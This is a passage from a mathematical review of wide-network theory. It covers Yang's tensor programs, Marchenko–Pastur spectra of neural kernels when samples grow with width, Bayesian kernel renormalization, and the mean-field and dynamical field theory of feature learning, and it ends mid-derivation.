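The method writes the computation as a list of such operations, called a tensor program. If a weight matrix $W$ multiplies a vector $z$ to give $y=Wz$, its contribution to the NTK of two inputs is a product of two averages,

$$\frac{dy\cdot d\bar y}{N}\;\times\;\frac{z\cdot\bar z}{N},$$

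where $dy$ is the gradient of the output with respect to $y$, multiplied by $\sqrt N$, and the bar marks the second input. If the network uses $W$ several times, there is one product for each pair of uses. Yang's Master Theorem states that in a wide network the coordinates of every such vector behave like independent draws from a known distribution. Each average therefore converges to an expected value, which one can compute operation by operation.

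The backward pass is harder to analyze because it computes gradients by multiplying by the transposes $W^\top$ of the matrices used in the forward pass. Earlier calculations treated $W^\top$ as independent of $W$, which is called the gradient independence assumption. Yang proved that this assumption gives the right limit if the output weights have mean zero, are independent of all other weights and appear nowhere else in the network. Any terms caused by the dependence between $W$ and $W^\top$ are then multiplied by random output weights, so they cancel on average.

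A network that simply averages its last hidden layer violates this condition. Yang's example has a first layer whose $N$ outputs all equal 1, collected in the vector $x^1$. The second layer computes $h=Wx^1$, where the entries of $W$ have variance $1/N$, and the output is the average of the squares $h_n^2$. Multiplied by $N$, the gradient with respect to $x^1$ is

$$dx^1=2W^\top h=2W^\top W x^1.$$

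The diagonal entries of $W^\top W$ are close to 1, so the coordinates of $dx^1$ have mean 2. If $W^\top$ were independent of $W$, they would have mean 0 and variance 4. The average square of the coordinates, the kind of quantity that enters the NTK, tends to 8 instead of the 4 that independence would give, and widening the network does not correct the error. Yang also noted that, with an averaging output, widening the layers one at a time gives a different limit from widening them together.

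Tensor Programs II gives limits without rates. *Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs* (Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan, 2026) supplies rates for the forward pass. For activations with bounded slope, it bounds the error of each kernel entry by a constant times the sum of $1/\sqrt{N}$ over the hidden widths. The theorem does not make explicit how the constant depends on the architecture and the inputs, so it does not show how $N$ must grow with $P$. The result covers recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights at every step. Under an extra condition it also covers attention, provided the scores that compare positions are inner products divided by $N$. Dividing by $\sqrt{N}$ instead leaves the scores random at infinite width, a case that a later section takes up.

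In *MLPs at the EOC*, Terjék and González-Sánchez (2025) analyzed the full NTK of deep fully connected networks with ReLU-like activations, without using the gradient independence assumption. They showed that the dependence between $W$ and $W^\top$ causes an error that vanishes like $1/N$. They argue that the $k$-th layer needs a width proportional to $k^2$ to approximate the limit well. A later section covers growing depth.

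Their operator-norm bound contains $P$ only in a logarithm because they divide the kernel matrix by $P$, so it does not contradict the $\sqrt{P/N}$ rate. This division shrinks the error and the smallest eigenvalue by the same factor, so it does not reduce the width that a convergence proof needs. Using their bound to guarantee that the smallest eigenvalue stays above half its limiting value would require $N$ to grow like $P^2$.

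*Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves that in deep networks with smooth activations and normally distributed initial weights, each layer's contribution to the NTK converges to its limit uniformly over all pairs of inputs.

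## What happens when the number of training samples grows in proportion to the width?

In the proportional regime, the number of training samples $P$ and the width $N$ grow together with their ratio $r=P/N$ fixed. Every entry of the conjugate kernel (CK) still converges to its infinite-width limit, but the matrix as a whole does not, because the number of errors grows as fast as their size shrinks. The eigenvalue distribution converges to one that is wider than the limit kernel's. Because this distribution is deterministic, it still allows exact predictions, which can differ greatly from those of the infinite-width kernel.

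### How small errors add up

In the earlier sign network example, with 1,000 perpendicular inputs and 14,700 neurons, the limit kernel is the identity. The off-diagonal entries of the CK have a typical size of 0.008, yet a typical eigenvalue differs from 1 by about $\sqrt r\approx0.26$. Widening the network does not reduce this eigenvalue error if the number of samples grows in proportion. If $P$ and $N$ both double, the error in each entry shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt2$, but each column has twice as many entries, so the length of its error vector stays the same.

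The CK in this example equals $SS^\top/N$, where $S$ is a $P\times N$ matrix of independent random signs. In 1967 Marchenko and Pastur found the limiting spectrum of such matrices. For $r\le1$ its density is

$$\rho(\lambda)=\frac{\sqrt{(\lambda_+-\lambda)(\lambda-\lambda_-)}}{2\pi r\lambda},\qquad \lambda_\pm=(1\pm\sqrt r)^2,$$

between $\lambda_-$ and $\lambda_+$, and zero elsewhere. Benigni and Paquette (2025), in *Eigenvalue distribution of the Neural Tangent Kernel in the quadratic scaling*, restate the general theorem for independent entries with mean 0, variance 1 and finite moments, which covers random signs. With 14,700 neurons $r=0.068$, so the eigenvalues spread from 0.55 to 1.59.

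With only 1,000 neurons, $r=1$. The off-diagonal entries are still small, about 0.03, but the eigenvalues now fill the interval from 0 to 4. Half of them lie below 0.65, and a fifth below 0.1.

Suppose that gradient flow trains only the output weights, starting from zero. The CK then governs training, and the initial errors are the negated labels. Under the identity kernel, every error would have fallen to $e^{-10}$, or 0.005 percent, of its initial size by $t=10$. In the actual network, a fifth of the error patterns are still above $e^{-1}$, or 37 percent, of their initial size. For labels chosen independently of the hidden weights, the average squared error decays only like $1/\sqrt{2\pi t}$, which leaves 13 percent of its initial value at $t=10$.

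The two predictions agree at the start of training. For a unit vector $u$ chosen before the weights, $u\cdot Ku$ differs from 1 by at most about $\sqrt{2/N}$, so the loss initially falls at the rate the identity matrix predicts. The predictions diverge later, once only the slowly decaying patterns of error remain.

### The Marchenko–Pastur map

Most limit kernels are not the identity. In general, let $s_n=(\varphi(w_n\cdot x_1),\dots,\varphi(w_n\cdot x_P))$ be the vector of neuron $n$'s activations on all the inputs. If the activation has mean zero, the limit kernel $K_\infty$ is the covariance matrix of this vector, and the CK is an estimate of that covariance from $N$ observations. Statisticians face the same difficulty when they estimate the covariance of $P$ variables from not many more than $P$ observations.

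The Marchenko–Pastur map gives the spectrum of the estimate when that of the true covariance is known. It works with the Stieltjes transform, $m(z)=\int\frac{d\mu(\lambda)}{\lambda-z}$, which encodes a histogram $\mu$ as a function of a complex number $z$. The density at $\lambda$ is the imaginary part of $m$ just above $\lambda$ on the real axis, divided by $\pi$. If the true covariance has the limiting spectrum $\mu$, the transform of the estimate's spectrum solves

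$$m(z)=\int\frac{d\mu(x)}{x\,\big(1-r-r\,z\,m(z)\big)-z}.$$

When $\mu$ is a single spike at 1, the integral disappears and leaves a quadratic equation,

$$r z\,m^2-(1-r-z)\,m+1=0,$$

whose discriminant is $(z-\lambda_+)(z-\lambda_-)$. The solution has an imaginary part only where the discriminant is negative, between the two edges, and this imaginary part gives the density above.

The map preserves the mean of the spectrum. If the mean is 1, it adds exactly $r$ to the variance.

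### The spectrum of a deep network

Fan and Wang proved in 2020 that the CK of a deep network follows this map layer by layer. Their theorem assumes a fixed depth $L$, independent normal weights, and hidden layers whose widths grow in proportion to $P$. The activation must have bounded first and second derivatives, and its output must have mean 0 and variance 1 under the normal distribution. The derivative condition excludes the sign function, though the older theorem covers it when the inputs are perpendicular.

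The inputs must be nearly perpendicular to one another. Their lengths may differ from 1 by at most a small $\varepsilon$, no two may have an inner product larger than $\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon P^{1/4}$ must go to zero. The input matrix $X$ must also have bounded operator norm, so $D$ must again grow at least in proportion to $P$. Independent normal inputs satisfy these conditions, as do some mixtures of several classes.

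Let $\mu_0$ be the limiting spectrum of the input matrix $X^\top X$, and let $b=\mathbb E[\varphi'(\xi)]$ for a standard normal variable $\xi$. The limiting spectrum of layer $\ell$'s CK is then

$$\mu_\ell=\mathrm{MP}_{r}\big((1-b^2)+b^2\mu_{\ell-1}\big),$$

where $\mathrm{MP}_r$ is the Marchenko–Pastur map with that layer's ratio $r$. The expression in brackets is the spectrum of $(1-b^2)I+b^2K_{\ell-1}$, which approximates the expected kernel of layer $\ell$. For two inputs with a small inner product $c$, the expected product of activations is $b^2c$ plus terms of order $c^2$. These remaining terms are at most of order $\varepsilon^2$ per entry, so the average squared eigenvalue of the matrix they form is of order $P\varepsilon^4$. The condition $\varepsilon P^{1/4}\to0$ makes this negligible.

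For inputs of length 1 all these spectra have mean 1, and the variance $v_\ell$ obeys the recursion

$$v_\ell=b^4v_{\ell-1}+r.$$

Each layer therefore adds new noise and dampens what it receives from the layer below. If $b=0$, as for a centred cosine, the input spectrum has no effect, and every layer has the same Marchenko–Pastur law as the sign network.

For the linear activation $\varphi(z)=z$, $b=1$, so later layers do not dampen the noise. At infinite width the CK equals $X^\top X$ in every layer. In the proportional regime its spectrum becomes $\mathrm{MP}_r(\mu_0)$ after one layer, and each layer adds $r$ to the variance. Five layers with $r=0.5$ add 2.5 to the variance, while the mean eigenvalue is 1.

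The neural tangent kernel (NTK) reduces to a combination of CKs. For one hidden layer, the average that multiplies $x_i\cdot x_j$ in the hidden weights' part tends to $\mathbb E[\varphi'(\xi)^2]$ on the diagonal, and for nearly perpendicular inputs it is close to $b^2$. The NTK therefore has the same limiting spectrum as

$$K^{\rm CK}+b^2X^\top X+\big(\mathbb E[\varphi'(\xi)^2]-b^2\big)I.$$

For $L$ layers, Fan and Wang obtain the last layer's CK, plus the sum of $b^{2(L-\ell)}K_\ell$ over the earlier layers (counting the inputs as layer 0), plus a multiple of the identity. For a nonlinear activation, the identity term keeps the limiting spectrum away from zero, even when $N<P$.

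Fan and Wang tested the formulas on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using a network with five hidden layers of 10,000 neurons. Inner products between the normalized images ranged from about $-0.5$ to $0.5$, so some pairs were far from perpendicular. After they removed the ten strongest directions of variation from the images, the range narrowed to $\pm0.2$, and the predicted spectra of both kernels closely matched the observed ones. Without this step, the CK prediction still matched but the NTK prediction did not, which shows that a few strong directions shared by many inputs are enough to make the NTK approximation inaccurate.

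The theorem describes only the bulk of the spectrum in an untrained network. Studies from 2022 and 2024, which Benigni and Paquette cite, have since analysed the CK's largest eigenvalue. When Fan and Wang trained a network with three hidden layers of 800 neurons on 1,000 inputs, with labels generated by a single neuron, the bulk stretched and a few eigenvalues separated from it in both kernels. The two leading eigenvectors of the trained CK explained 96 percent of the variance in the labels.

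The same pattern appeared in a network with four hidden layers trained to tell airplanes from automobiles in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. A classifier using only the two leading components of the CK labelled 51.4 percent of the training images correctly before training, about the same as guessing, and 96.8 percent afterwards.

### Regression on random features

A deterministic spectrum is enough to predict some learning outcomes exactly. The simplest case is random-feature regression, which leaves the hidden weights at their random values and fits only the output weights. One minimizes the sum of squared errors plus a ridge penalty, which is $\kappa$ times the squared length of the output weight vector. The resulting mean squared training error is

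$$\frac{\kappa^2}{P}\,\big\|(K^{\rm CK}+\kappa I)^{-1}y\big\|^2.$$

In the sign network, with labels chosen independently of the weights, this tends to the labels' mean square multiplied by

$$\kappa^2\int\frac{d\mu(\lambda)}{(\lambda+\kappa)^2},$$

where $\mu$ is the limiting spectrum. At $r=1$ the integral has a simple form, and the training error is the fraction $\sqrt{\kappa/(\kappa+4)}$ of the labels' mean square. With $\kappa=0.1$ this is 15.6 percent, whereas the identity kernel predicts 0.8 percent. The following values are for $P=1{,}000$ samples:

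| Width $N$ | $r$ | Typical off-diagonal entry | Eigenvalues | Training error at $\kappa=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 0 | 0 | All equal to 1 | 0.8% |
| 14,700 | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.55 to 1.59 | 1.0% |
| 4,000 | 0.25 | 0.016 | 0.25 to 2.25 | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.032 | 0 to 4 | 15.6% |
| 500 | 2 | 0.045 | Half equal to 0, the rest 0.17 to 5.83 | 50.6% |

The error on new inputs also depends on how those inputs relate to the training data. Fan and Wang note that a series of papers had computed this error for networks with one hidden layer, using the same limiting spectra and related quantities. These calculations reproduce double descent, in which the error falls as the network widens, rises to a peak near the width where the model can just fit all the training data, and then falls again.

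The sign network shows where the peak comes from. Without a ridge penalty, and with $r<1$, the fitted output weights have squared length

$$y\cdot (K^{\rm CK})^{-1}y\approx\frac{\|y\|^2}{1-r}.$$

This diverges as $N$ falls to $P$, because the smallest eigenvalues approach zero and their inverses amplify any noise in the labels.

According to Wang and Zhu, random-feature regression in the proportional regime approaches its lowest test error as $N/P$ goes to infinity, where it coincides with regression on the limit kernel.

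### From the proportional regime to infinite width

When $N$ grows faster than $P$, the CK concentrates. Wang and Zhu also proved that the spectrum of the scaled error $\sqrt{N/P}\,(K^{\rm CK}-K^{\rm CK}_\infty)$ approaches a deformed semicircle law. If $b=0$ or the inputs are perpendicular, this is the ordinary semicircle law, whose density is a half-ellipse between $-2$ and $2$. Otherwise the spectrum of the inputs deforms it. Their theorem covers centred ReLU as well as smooth activations. The NTK's error has the same limit, because the hidden weights' part of the NTK has a much smaller error than the CK.

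The semicircle law agrees with the exact edges of the sign network's error spectrum, $r\pm2\sqrt r$. Dividing these by $\sqrt r$ gives $\sqrt r\pm2$, which tends to the semicircle's edges, $\pm2$, as $r$ goes to zero. The exact edges also show that the earlier guarantees were conservative. For $P=1{,}000$, the operator-norm error falls to 0.05 at about 1.6 million neurons, whereas the matrix Bernstein inequality guarantees this only at 9.9 million.

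Wang and Zhu showed that, for random-feature regression with labels of bounded size, the network's training error differs from that of the limit kernel by at most order $\sqrt{P/N}$. The infinite-width prediction is therefore accurate when the width is much larger than the number of samples, but the table shows that it fails as the two become comparable.

### When samples are as numerous as weights

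The hidden weights' part of the NTK concentrates up to much larger $P$ than the CK does. For random inputs, $x_i\cdot x_j$ has a typical size of $1/\sqrt D$, and it multiplies an average over neurons whose error is of order $1/\sqrt N$. Each off-diagonal entry therefore has a random error of order $1/\sqrt{ND}$, and the errors in one column form a vector of length about $\sqrt{P/(ND)}$. This length vanishes in the proportional regime and remains of order one when $P$ grows in proportion to $ND$, the number of hidden weights.

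Benigni and Paquette study this quadratic scaling, with $N$ proportional to $D$ and $P$ proportional to $ND$. They treat one hidden layer with normal hidden weights, bounded random output weights, and inputs whose coordinates are independent. The derivative $\varphi'$ must be continuous, which excludes ReLU. They prove that the NTK has a limiting spectrum given by a Marchenko–Pastur map with ratio $P/(ND)$. The hidden weights' part of the NTK consists of inner products of $P$ gradient vectors with $ND$ coordinates each, so $ND$ plays the role that $N$ plays for the CK. The CK part has rank at most $N$, which is negligible next to $P$, so it does not affect the bulk.

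The map acts on a spectrum that depends on the activation and the output weights. When the output weights are $\pm1$ and the activation is odd, like tanh, that spectrum is a single spike at the variance of $\varphi'(\xi)$. The bulk of the NTK's eigenvalues then follows the same law as the sign network's CK, apart from a constant factor, and its lower edge reaches zero when $P=ND$, where the network has about as many weights as training samples.

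Benigni and Paquette also remark that in the proportional regime the part from the hidden weights only shifts the CK's spectrum by a constant. By Fan and Wang's formula, this is true when $b=0$, but otherwise the term $b^2X^\top X$ remains.

### Bayesian networks at a fixed ratio

Random-feature regression keeps the hidden weights fixed, whereas a Bayesian network adjusts all the weights without depending on the details of a training algorithm. Its prior is the initial distribution of the weights. Its posterior is proportional to the prior times $e^{-\text{loss}/T}$, where the loss is half the sum of squared errors and the temperature $T$ controls how closely the network must fit the data. At infinite width with fixed $P$, the posterior of the outputs is that of Gaussian process regression with kernel $K_\infty$, the limit of the last layer's CK.

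Physicists find that, at fixed $r$, the data rescale this kernel. Li and Sompolinsky derived the effect for deep linear networks in 2021, and Pacelli and colleagues extended it to one nonlinear hidden layer in 2023. For fixed hidden weights, the outputs are normal with covariance $K^{\rm CK}$, so their overall distribution depends on the kernel only through averages of $\exp(-\tfrac12\,s\cdot K^{\rm CK}s)$ over the random hidden weights, for vectors $s$ in sample space.

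Suppose $K^{\rm CK}$ is a Wishart matrix, meaning an average of $N$ outer products of independent normal vectors, here with covariance $K_\infty$. Then

$$s\cdot K^{\rm CK}s=q\;s\cdot K_\infty s,$$

where $q$ is an average of $N$ squared standard normal variables and has the same distribution for every $s$. The outputs behave as if the kernel were $qK_\infty$, so a single random number replaces the whole random matrix.

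Before training, values of $q$ away from 1 have a probability of order $e^{-N(q-1-\ln q)/2}$. The $P$ labels contribute an exponent of order $P$. With $P$ fixed, the first factor wins and $q=1$. With $P$ proportional to $N$ the two compete, and $q$ settles at the minimum of

$$q-\ln q+\frac1N\ln\det\Big(I+\frac{q}{T}K_\infty\Big)+\frac1N\,y\cdot(TI+qK_\infty)^{-1}y.$$

As $T\to0$, this condition becomes $q^2-(1-r)q-rh=0$, with $h=y\cdot K_\infty^{-1}y/P$. Labels typical of the infinite-width Gaussian process have $h=1$, so $q=1$ for every $r$. Doubling the labels gives $h=4$, and the kernel then grows by a factor of 2 at $r=1$ but only 1.17 at $r=0.068$.

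In the same limit, $q$ cancels from the posterior mean, which is $K_\infty(x,X)K_\infty^{-1}y$, where $K_\infty(x,X)$ lists the kernel values between $x$ and the training inputs. The average prediction is therefore the same as at infinite width. However, the variance of the predictions is proportional to $q$, which changes the expected test error.

*Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (Baglioni, Keup and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating the kernels of deep nonlinear networks as if they were Wishart matrices, although they are not. Its equivalent Wishart ansatz passes each layer's random kernel through the infinite-width formulas of the layers above and assumes that the result fluctuates around its mean like a Wishart matrix. Each of the $L$ hidden layers then contributes one factor $q_\ell$, and the product of these factors, which depends on the data, rescales the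 kernel. The assumption is exact for linear networks but unproven for nonlinear ones. It needs to hold only for the vectors $s$ that dominate the calculation.

Baglioni and colleagues compared the ansatz with simulations that sampled weights from the posterior, mostly by gradient descent with added noise. The fully connected networks had 200 neurons per layer, up to about ten layers, and ratios $P/N$ as high as 2.5. The data were handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 images and random inputs. The ansatz accounted for 95 to 99 percent of the gap between the infinite-width predictions and the simulated training and test errors, measured by squared relative errors and averaged over the datasets.

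The agreement worsens when both depth and $P/N$ are large. On random inputs with ReLU activations and $P/N=2.5$, the predictions deviate from the simulations beyond three layers. On CIFAR-10, with the same activations and $P/N$ but six or more layers, the simulated network stays for a long time, sometimes millions of updates, at the errors that the ansatz predicts, and then suddenly drops to lower training and test errors. The drop becomes sharper as $N$ and $P$ grow together, so it is not an artefact of small networks, and it occurs with four different sampling algorithms. Baglioni and colleagues know of no mechanism that explains it.

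For convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in an image, the ansatz yields a matrix instead of a single factor, and this matrix reweights pairs of image positions. It does not cancel from the posterior mean, so a finite ratio $P/N$ changes the average predictions too.

In a fully connected network, the simple rescaling of the output kernel conceals larger changes in the hidden layer. Corti, Pacelli and colleagues (2025), in *Microscopic and collective signatures of feature learning in neural networks*, calculate the posterior average of the CK for one hidden layer. At $T\to0$ it is

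$$\langle K^{\rm CK}_{ij}\rangle=\Big(1-\frac1N\Big)K_{\infty,ij}+\frac{y_iy_j}{qN}.$$

Each kernel entry differs from its infinite-width value by only order $1/N$. But for labels $\pm1$, the corrections $y_iy_j/(qN)$ together form a matrix with eigenvalue $r/q$, which does not vanish as the network grows.

This changes the geometry of the hidden layer. Corti and colleagues measure the squared distance between the average activation vectors of two equally large classes. With perpendicular inputs and $K_\infty=I$, it is $4/r$ before training and $4/r+4/q$ afterwards. Here $h=1$, which gives $q=1$, so the outputs have the same posterior as at infinite width. Yet at $r=1$ the squared distance doubles from 4 to 8. In the 14,700-neuron example it would grow by only 7 percent.

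On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance first rises and then falls as the temperature increases. The peak nearly disappears when Corti and colleagues randomize the labels, so it depends largely on real structure in the data. At fixed $r$, training also creates correlations between the hidden weights that connect one neuron to different input coordinates. These correlations grow roughly in proportion to $r$, and they are absent at infinite width.

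## How can a kernel change during training and still be predictable?

When the number of training samples $P$ stays fixed, the scaling of the output determines whether a wide network's kernels change during training. If the sum over the $N$ neurons is divided by $\sqrt N$, the change shrinks to zero as the width grows. Dividing by $N$ instead, with a matching increase in the learning rate, lets the kernels change by an amount that does not shrink with the width. This change can still be predictable because all sufficiently wide networks follow nearly the same path, and dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT) gives equations for that path.

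### How far one neuron moves

In the one-hidden-layer network with output factor $1/\sqrt N$, gradient flow changes the input weights of neuron $n$ at the rate

$$\frac{dw_n}{dt}=-\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{j=1}^P e_j\,a_n\,\varphi'(w_n\cdot x_j)\,x_j.$$

Everything inside the sum is of order one, so each weight moves by about $1/\sqrt N$, as mentioned earlier. Each neuron's contribution to the output then changes by about $1/N$, and the $N$ changes add up to a change of order one.

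The changes to individual neurons mostly cancel in the kernels. Each neuron's term in the conjugate kernel (CK) changes by about $1/\sqrt N$, but the sign of the change depends on the random output weight $a_n$, so the average over neurons changes by only about $1/N$. With 10,000 neurons, a weight moves by roughly 0.01 and a kernel entry by roughly 0.0001, which is far less than the 0.01 difference between the entry and its infinite-width limit before training.

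Mean-field scaling divides by $N$ instead:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\gamma N}\sum_{n=1}^N a_n\,\varphi(w_n\cdot x),\qquad \text{learning rate }\gamma^2N.$$

The constant $\gamma$ is the richness. The gradient with respect to $w_n$ is now of order $1/(\gamma N)$, and multiplying it by the learning rate gives

$$\frac{dw_n}{dt}=-\gamma\sum_{j=1}^P e_j\,a_n\,\varphi'(w_n\cdot x_j)\,x_j.$$

A neuron's weights therefore move by an amount of order $\gamma$ at any width. The output again changes by order one, since $N\times\frac{1}{\gamma N}\times\gamma=1$. For small $\gamma$ the kernels change by order $\gamma^2$.

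If the neural tangent kernel (NTK) includes the learning rate, its formula is the same as before, so training starts at the same speed for every $\gamma$. Setting $\gamma=1/\sqrt N$ recovers the $1/\sqrt N$ scaling with learning rate 1. The lazy regime, in which the kernel barely changes during training, is therefore the mean-field network with $\gamma$ close to zero.

The untrained output also differs. With fixed $\gamma$, it is a random sum of order $1/(\gamma\sqrt N)$, which vanishes as the network widens. An infinitely wide mean-field network outputs exactly zero before training, so its predictions don't depend on a random initial function.

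### Which scalings have a limit

*Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) classifies all scalings by powers of $N$. The weights of layer $\ell$ are $N^{-a_\ell}$ times the trainable parameters, which start from a normal distribution with standard deviation $N^{-b_\ell}$. The learning rate is proportional to $N^{-c}$. If the learning rate is too large for the given $a_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, the activations or outputs diverge as $N \to \infty$. If it is too small, the network's function does not change in any finite time in this limit.

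They proved that for everything between these extremes, the infinite-width limit either lets the last layer's activations evolve or is gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but never both. This rules out higher-order extensions of the NTK equation as infinite-width limits. The theorem concerns a training time that does not grow with $N$, so it does not contradict an earlier toy model in which large learning rates drive a network out of the kernel regime over a time of order $\ln N$.

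For one hidden layer, the main cases are:

| Scaling | $a_1,\,a_2$ | $b_1,\,b_2$ | $c$ | Result at infinite width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default in the software library PyTorch | $0,\,0$ | $0,\,\tfrac12$ | $0$ | Blows up |
| The same, with learning rate divided by $N$ | $0,\,0$ | $0,\,\tfrac12$ | $1$ | Fixed kernel |
| NTK | $0,\,\tfrac12$ | $0,\,0$ | $0$ | Fixed kernel |
| NTK, with learning rate divided by $N$ | $0,\,\tfrac12$ | $0,\,0$ | $1$ | Learns nothing |
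| Mean-field | $0,\,1$ | $0,\,0$ | $-1$ | Features change |
| Maximal update | $-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac12$ | $\tfrac12,\,\tfrac12$ | $0$ | Same as mean-field |

Yang and Hu's maximal update parametrization lets the weights of every layer in a deep network change as much as possible without blowing up, at a learning rate that does not depend on the width. In their experiments with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10 images, the largest usable learning rate fell like $1/N$ under the default scaling and stayed constant under theirs.

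They also computed the infinite-width limit for Word2Vec, which represents words as vectors. In the NTK limit the vectors were essentially random, while in the feature-learning limit the names of American cities and states formed separate groups. On word analogies, the feature-learning limit outperformed both the NTK and finite-width networks, which approached it as they widened. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extended the classification to general architectures and to adaptive optimizers, which adjust the step size of each weight separately.

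### How long the frozen kernel remains accurate

The frozen-kernel approximation replaces the network with its linearization, the first-order expansion of the output in the weights around their initial values. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach showed in 2019 that this works for any smooth model whose output is multiplied by a large factor $\alpha$, with the learning rate divided by $\alpha^2$. For the network above, $\alpha=1/\gamma$. For the square loss, their bound on the error grows like $T^2/\alpha$, where $T$ is the training time.

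Boix-Adserà and Littwin (2023), in *Tight conditions for when the NTK approximation is valid*, reduced $T^2$ to $T$. Let $R_0$ be the initial loss, and let $c$ bound how fast the gradient of the model changes as the weights move. The outputs of the trained model and of its linearization then differ at time $T$ by at most

$$\frac{6\,c\,R_0\,T}{\alpha}.$$

Since the loss cannot fall below zero, the weights move at most $\sqrt{TR_0}/\alpha$, so the gradients change by at most $c\sqrt{TR_0}/\alpha$. A change of size $B$ in the gradients alters the solution of the error equation by at most about $B\sqrt T$ relative to the initial error. Combining these estimates gives a bound proportional to $T/\alpha$, though the full proof also has to handle a kernel that changes during training. The error of a model with a single weight, $w/\sqrt T+cw^2/2$, matches this bound up to a constant factor, so no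 general bound can have a better dependence on $T$ and $\alpha$. Training until $T=1{,}000$ requires $\alpha$ of order a thousand, whereas the older bound required a million.

Under NTK scaling $\alpha=\sqrt N$, so the error is of order $T/\sqrt N$ and the width has to grow like $T^2$ to keep it fixed. This is a worst case that allows some patterns in the training errors to shrink arbitrarily slowly. If the limiting NTK has a positive smallest eigenvalue, the training errors decay exponentially and the weights soon stop moving. *Wide Neural Networks* (Carvalho, Costa and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for one hidden layer and the square loss, the NTK's entries then stay within about $\sqrt{\ln N/N}$ of their limits for all time.

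Classification usually uses the cross-entropy loss instead. The network outputs one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The loss compares these with target probabilities, usually 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Softmax reaches 1 only when the logits are infinitely far apart, so the loss has no minimum, and the weights move without bound if training never stops. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (2025) shows that the NTK convergence known from regression therefore fails for cross-entropy over unlimited training. The theorem of Jacot and colleagues still applies on any fixed time interval, because the accumulated errors remain bounded there.

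Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, found two ways to restore it. One is to add a penalty proportional to the squared distance of the weights from their initial values. The other is to give every class a positive target probability, as in label smoothing, a common training technique. With two classes and targets of 0.95 and 0.05, the optimal logits differ by $\ln 19\approx2.9$, which a small movement of many weights can produce. In both cases the network's logits stay within a constant times $(\ln N)^c/\sqrt N$ of those of the linearized model, at all times and for all inputs in a bounded region. (With label smoothing and the ordinary softmax, this holds after subtracting the average logit, which does not affect the probabilities.)

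Plenk and colleagues treat the softmax as part of the loss. A 2020 result had already shown that the NTK of the softmax probabilities does not stay constant. Plenk and colleagues' theorem assumes a fixed number of samples and smooth activations.

### One neuron in a common environment

In the mean-field limit the kernel changes during training, so an equation for the errors alone is not enough. *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2022) derives a closed set of equations for the kernels and errors together. The idea is easiest to see with one hidden layer.

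Let $\Delta_i=y_i-f(x_i)$ be the remaining error with its sign reversed, and let $h_i=w\cdot x_i$ be a neuron's preactivation, the number it receives on input $x_i$ before applying $\varphi$. Integrating the gradient flow over time gives, for every neuron,

$$h_i(t)=h_i(0)+\gamma\int_0^t ds\sum_{j=1}^P\Delta_j(s)\,(x_i\cdot x_j)\,a(s)\,\varphi'(h_j(s)),$$

$$a(t)=a(0)+\gamma\int_0^t ds\sum_{j=1}^P\Delta_j(s)\,\varphi(h_j(s)).$$

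The neurons differ only in their starting values. The $h_i(0)$ are normal variables with covariance $x_i\cdot x_j$, and $a(0)$ is an independent standard normal variable. Each neuron depends on the others only through the errors $\Delta_j(s)$.

Suppose that these errors are deterministic functions of time. The neurons are then independent at all times, and the law of large numbers turns the kernels into averages over one random neuron:

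$$K^{\rm NTK}_{ij}(t)=\big\langle\varphi(h_i)\varphi(h_j)\big\rangle+(x_i\cdot x_j)\big\langle a^2\varphi'(h_i)\varphi'(h_j)\big\rangle .$$

Angle brackets denote this average. The NTK is therefore deterministic, and so are the errors, since $d\Delta/dt=-K^{\rm NTK}(t)\Delta$. This is consistent with the original assumption. The kernel can change because every neuron changes, and it remains predictable because no single neuron affects the average. A later section covers the equation for the density of neurons, which describes the same limit.

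### Deep networks: separating the initial weights from the updates

A deep network needs more care, because the random matrix between two hidden layers affects all their neurons together. Let $W^\ell$ be the matrix that maps layer $\ell$ to layer $\ell+1$, with independent standard normal entries at the start:

$$h^{1}_i=W^0x_i,\qquad h^{\ell+1}_i=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}W^\ell\varphi(h^\ell_i),\qquad f(x_i)=\frac{1}{\gamma N}\,a\cdot\varphi(h^L_i).$$

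The backward pass computes the gradient signals $g^\ell_i=\gamma N\,\partial f(x_i)/\partial h^\ell_i$. They satisfy

$$g^\ell_i=\varphi'(h^\ell_i)\,z^\ell_i,\qquad z^\ell_i=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}(W^\ell)^\top g^{\ell+1}_i,\qquad z^L_i=a.$$

Two kernels per layer summarize the activity. Each compares a pair of inputs at a pair of times:

$$\Phi^\ell_{ij}(t,s)=\frac1N\varphi(h^\ell_i(t))\cdot\varphi(h^\ell_j(s)),\qquad G^\ell_{ij}(t,s)=\frac1N g^\ell_i(t)\cdot g^\ell_j(s).$$

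At equal times $\Phi^\ell$ is the CK of layer $\ell$. The NTK is $\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}G^{\ell+1}_{ij}(t,t)\,\Phi^\ell_{ij}(t,t)$, with $\Phi^0_{ij}=x_i\cdot x_j$ and $G^{L+1}=1$.

Gradient flow adds to each weight matrix a sum of products of gradient signals and activations:

$$W^\ell(t)=W^\ell(0)+\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt N}\int_0^t ds\sum_j\Delta_j(s)\,g^{\ell+1}_j(s)\,\varphi(h^\ell_j(s))^\top.$$

Multiplying this by $\varphi(h^\ell_i(t))/\sqrt N$ gives the preactivations of the next layer. The activations then appear only in an inner product, which is a kernel:

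$$h^{\ell+1}_i(t)=\underbrace{\frac{1}{\sqrt N}W^\ell(0)\,\varphi(h^\ell_i(t))}_{\chi^{\ell+1}_i(t)}+\gamma\int_0^t ds\sum_j\Delta_j(s)\,\Phi^\ell_{ij}(t,s)\,g^{\ell+1}_j(s).$$

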